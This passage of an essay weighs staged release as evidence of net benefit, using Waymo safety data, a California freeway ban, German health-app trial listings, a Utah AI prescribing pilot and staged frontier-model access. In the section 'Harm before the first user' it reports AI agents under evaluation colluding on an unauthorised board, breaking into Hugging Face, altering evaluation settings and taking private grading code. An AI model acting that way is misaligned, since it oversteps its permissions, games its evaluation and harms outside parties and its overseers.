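|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | −82% |
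| Crashes in which an airbag opened | about 80 | about 437 | −82% |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | −95% |

The evidence on injuries is strong. Waymo adjusted the injury crash rate for human drivers upward because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, but without that adjustment Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the insurer-funded research group IIHS, found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles.

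Waymo compares its cars with the average for all drivers in the same places, including drunk drivers and people in old cars. That is the right comparison for estimating what happens when its cars replace ordinary traffic, but someone choosing between a Waymo and a taxi with a sober driver would need a different one. Total crashes could also rise despite the lower crash rate, but at these rates people would have to travel more than five times as far.

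It is still unclear whether Waymo's cars reduce deaths. Waymo says that it hasn't driven enough miles to detect a difference and doesn't report deaths separately. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance. If Waymo's cars cut the death rate by 80%, they would still have a 45% chance of causing at least one death. Even if there were only one, that would be weak evidence that the cars are safer, because cars no safer than human drivers would cause at most one death about one time in five. The drop in serious injuries is encouraging, since deaths have many of the same causes, but serious injuries are a surrogate endpoint for deaths.

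Waiting for proof about deaths would also have had a downside. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* argues that keeping driverless cars off the road until they are nearly flawless could lead to hundreds of thousands of additional deaths. The argument depends on early driverless cars being at least somewhat safer than human drivers, and the injury data are useful for checking that.

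### California's freeway ban

Waymo's analysis excludes freeways, where its cars had driven relatively few miles. Freeways were therefore a new stage, and the cars' record on city streets was weak evidence of how they would perform on freeways.

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May and filed a recall report describing more than a dozen similar incursions. It resumed the rides later in the year, but the problem came back. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard". Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo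 pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that the company then paused freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them.

This is roughly how a staged release should work. Officials acted on near misses, which happen far more often than deaths, and Waymo said nobody was hurt in the construction zone. The state withdrew permission only for the use that had gone wrong, driverless freeway driving, so rides on city streets could continue. Before its driverless cars return to freeways, Waymo has to prove they reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. It can gather some of that proof with trained staff behind the wheel.

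### German health apps on trial

Since 2020, German doctors have been able to prescribe certain health apps, and public insurers pay for them. Before listing an app, a federal agency normally requires proof that the app improves patients' health or care. If the proof isn't ready, the agency can list a lower-risk app on trial for 12 months, or 24 at most. Higher-risk apps need the proof before they are listed.

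GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), the national association of public health insurers, counted 74 apps listed by the end of 2025. Only 14 had proof from the start. The other 60 entered on trial, with these results:

| Result by the end of 2025 | Apps |
|---|---|
| Gained a permanent listing | 34 |
| Lost their listing | 16 |
| Still on trial | 10 |

Nearly a third of the 50 apps with a final decision therefore failed to stay on the list. One in five of those that stayed did so with limits on their original use. Removal doesn't always mean an app was useless. In an earlier count, *Provisional Listing of Digital Healthcare Applications Digas Improves Patients' Access to Healthcare* attributes six removals to insufficient evidence of benefit, four to makers withdrawing their apps and one to an unfinished study.

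The deadline gave makers a reason to run good studies. According to the *DiGA-Report 2025* (2026) from the makers' association, Spitzenverband Digitale Gesundheitsversorgung, every app with a permanent listing was supported by randomised trials. This record is much better than that of AI devices cleared in the United States.

The trial period is expensive for insurers, who must pay the maker's chosen price in the first year. That price averages €544, compared with €227 after negotiation. If a trial lasts longer than a year, insurers keep paying the higher price and claim the difference back later, but some makers have become insolvent before repaying it. Some apps have stayed on trial for more than 24 months, in some cases because of lawsuits. The insurers' association, which has an obvious interest in paying less, wants to abolish trial listings. Its complaint still shows that a deadline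 is useful only if someone can enforce it.

Provisional listing suits these apps because the main uncertainty is whether they work, and an app that doesn't work mostly wastes money and the patient's time. For a frontier model, the greater uncertainty may be whether it will cause a catastrophe, and a deadline for proving benefits does not limit that risk.

### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah is loosening supervision of a medical AI system in steps. Its one-year pilot lets software from Nolla Health issue first prescriptions for acne treatments that patients apply to the skin, according to Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of review by physicians:

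| Patients | What the physician does | Upper bound on serious errors if none occurs by the end of the stage |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it | 3% |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews each decision afterwards | 0.6% |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the sample |

The last column applies the rule of three. A 0.6% bound may be good enough for acne creams, which rarely do lasting harm, but it would be far too high for heart drugs. A reaction that affects 1 patient in 10,000 has about a 5% chance of appearing among the first 500 patients.

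The number of patients sets a minimum amount of evidence but no standard for how good the results must be. A full set of conditions would also include the error rate at which supervision tightens again. A physician's approval is a surrogate endpoint, because it shows that the software prescribes as a doctor would, not that the patient's skin improves. To measure net benefit, Utah would also need to know how many of these patients would otherwise have seen a doctor and how many would have gone untreated.

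### Who gets a frontier model first

Anthropic staged access to its Mythos models by type of user. In April 2026 it released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, mainly to find and fix flaws in important software. In June it released a newer model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with filters on dangerous subjects, and to vetted users as Claude Mythos 5, with fuller abilities. By November, organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

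Giving defenders early access makes sense in cybersecurity because they can fix flaws before attackers have an equally good model. Anthropic has counted more than 33,000 serious flaws found with Claude, which shows how much defenders can find but not how many attacks they prevented.

Before access widened in June, evaluators had also learned more about the danger. The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network. Because of its uplift studies, Anthropic had assumed, as a precaution, that Mythos 5 could help people with basic training build weapons. This assumption supported putting filters on the public version.

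But evidence about Mythos Preview applied only partly to Fable 5, which was a newer model with different safeguards. Later patients in a drug trial normally get the same drug as the first ones, but AI developers often change the product between stages, so some of the evidence has to be gathered again. Some lessons also came too late to affect the June release. Anthropic disclosed only in August that its filters had long missed contractors' conversations and that its models had broken into real websites during tests.

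A vetted group can show how much good a model does for skilled, honest users, but it reveals little about misuse, since the vetting is meant to keep misusers out. Opening the first stage to the public wouldn't help much either. If one person in a million would use the model to attempt a mass attack, a random group of 10,000 has a 1% chance of including such a person.

### When a stage can't be reversed

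Releasing a model in stages depends on being able to withdraw it, and a developer gives up that ability when it publishes the model's weights. The developer can still run the model on its own servers first and publish the weights later. But publication is then the last stage, and the developer cannot undo it if problems appear afterwards, so publishing needs stronger evidence than the earlier stages.

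A developer can only partly recall a model, even one that runs on its own servers. Withdrawing the model stops further use on those servers, but anyone who has already received a working attack plan still has the plan. Rivals may also have trained their own models on its answers, and thieves may have copied the weights.

### Catastrophes too rare for a small group

An uneventful first stage provides almost no evidence about the risk of a very rare disaster. The earlier model had a 1 in 10 chance of being dangerous, and if dangerous, it would add a 1 in 2,000 chance of catastrophe each year. If 1% of the eventual users have access for a year, and the danger is proportional to the number of users, a dangerous model would have a 1 in 200,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in that year. After a year without one, the probability that the model is dangerous falls from 10% to about 9.99996%. A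 full year of general release without a catastrophe would lower it only to 9.996%.

Warning signs are more common than disasters, and a developer can include them in its conditions for stopping. For example, it could count successful attempts to get around its filters, as California counted cars in construction zones. Finding many is a good reason to stop, but finding none is a weaker reason to continue, because a skilled attacker may wait for general release or leave no trace that the developer recognises.

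### Effects outside the test group

A driverless car can injure people who never agreed to take part in a trial, but only those near it. A computer worm or an engineered virus could start with one user of an AI system and reach people everywhere. Limiting the first stage to 1% of users might make such an event less likely, but it wouldn't reduce the harm if one happened.

Benefits can also change as access widens. A small first stage could show an advantage that mostly disappears once everyone has the same tool, as in the example of 100 people applying for ten jobs. In a staged release, a developer can check for this by randomly choosing whole towns to receive access. The developer would need many towns, because people in the same town affect one another, so each town counts more like one observation than like thousands.

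### Harm before the first user

A model can do harm before any customer uses it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI said that five agents also ran commands on its research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

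OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued the company in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable. The evaluation produced useful evidence about how the agents behave in groups, but an outside company bore some of the harm.

The harm from such tests matters when a developer decides whether to run them, but not when it later decides whether to release the model, because by then the harm is the same either way. Waiting was $2 billion better than an irreversible release in the earlier comparison, which left out any harm from the year of study. If the study carried a 1 in 100,000 chance of the same catastrophe, its expected harm would be $1.3 billion and the advantage of waiting would shrink to $0.7 billion.

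A developer can reduce this risk by treating internal testing as a stage with its own conditions. For example, it could start with a few agents on machines with no outside connection, check that monitoring catches forbidden communication, and only then run a thousand.

### Which parts of the claim stages can prove

| Part of a net-benefit claim | What a staged release can prove | What it leaves open |
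|---|---|---|
| Benefit to each user | The average gain, if a random group gets access first | Whether the gain lasts when everyone has the product |
| Common harms | Their rate, with a margin that narrows as the group grows | Rates among people and in settings that the group didn't include |
| Safeguards | Whether they are running, and how often they fail in ordinary use | How well they resist a determined attacker |
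| Rare catastrophe | That some warning signs have appeared | The probability of the catastrophe |
| Reversibility | That the developer can switch the product off | What happens to published or stolen copies, and to knowledge that users keep |

Staging is therefore much better at measuring small benefits to very many people than at measuring a small chance of catastrophe. Measuring the benefits more precisely still helps, because they determine how much risk a release can justify. In the break-even example, a benefit of $100 for each of 100 million users justified a yearly risk of up to 1 in 13,000. If a first stage confirmed the $100 to within 10%, and the gain held up at full scale, the break-even probability would lie between about 1 in 14,400 and 1 in 11,800. The developer would then know fairly precisely how low the risk had to be, but would still need other evidence that it was that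 low.
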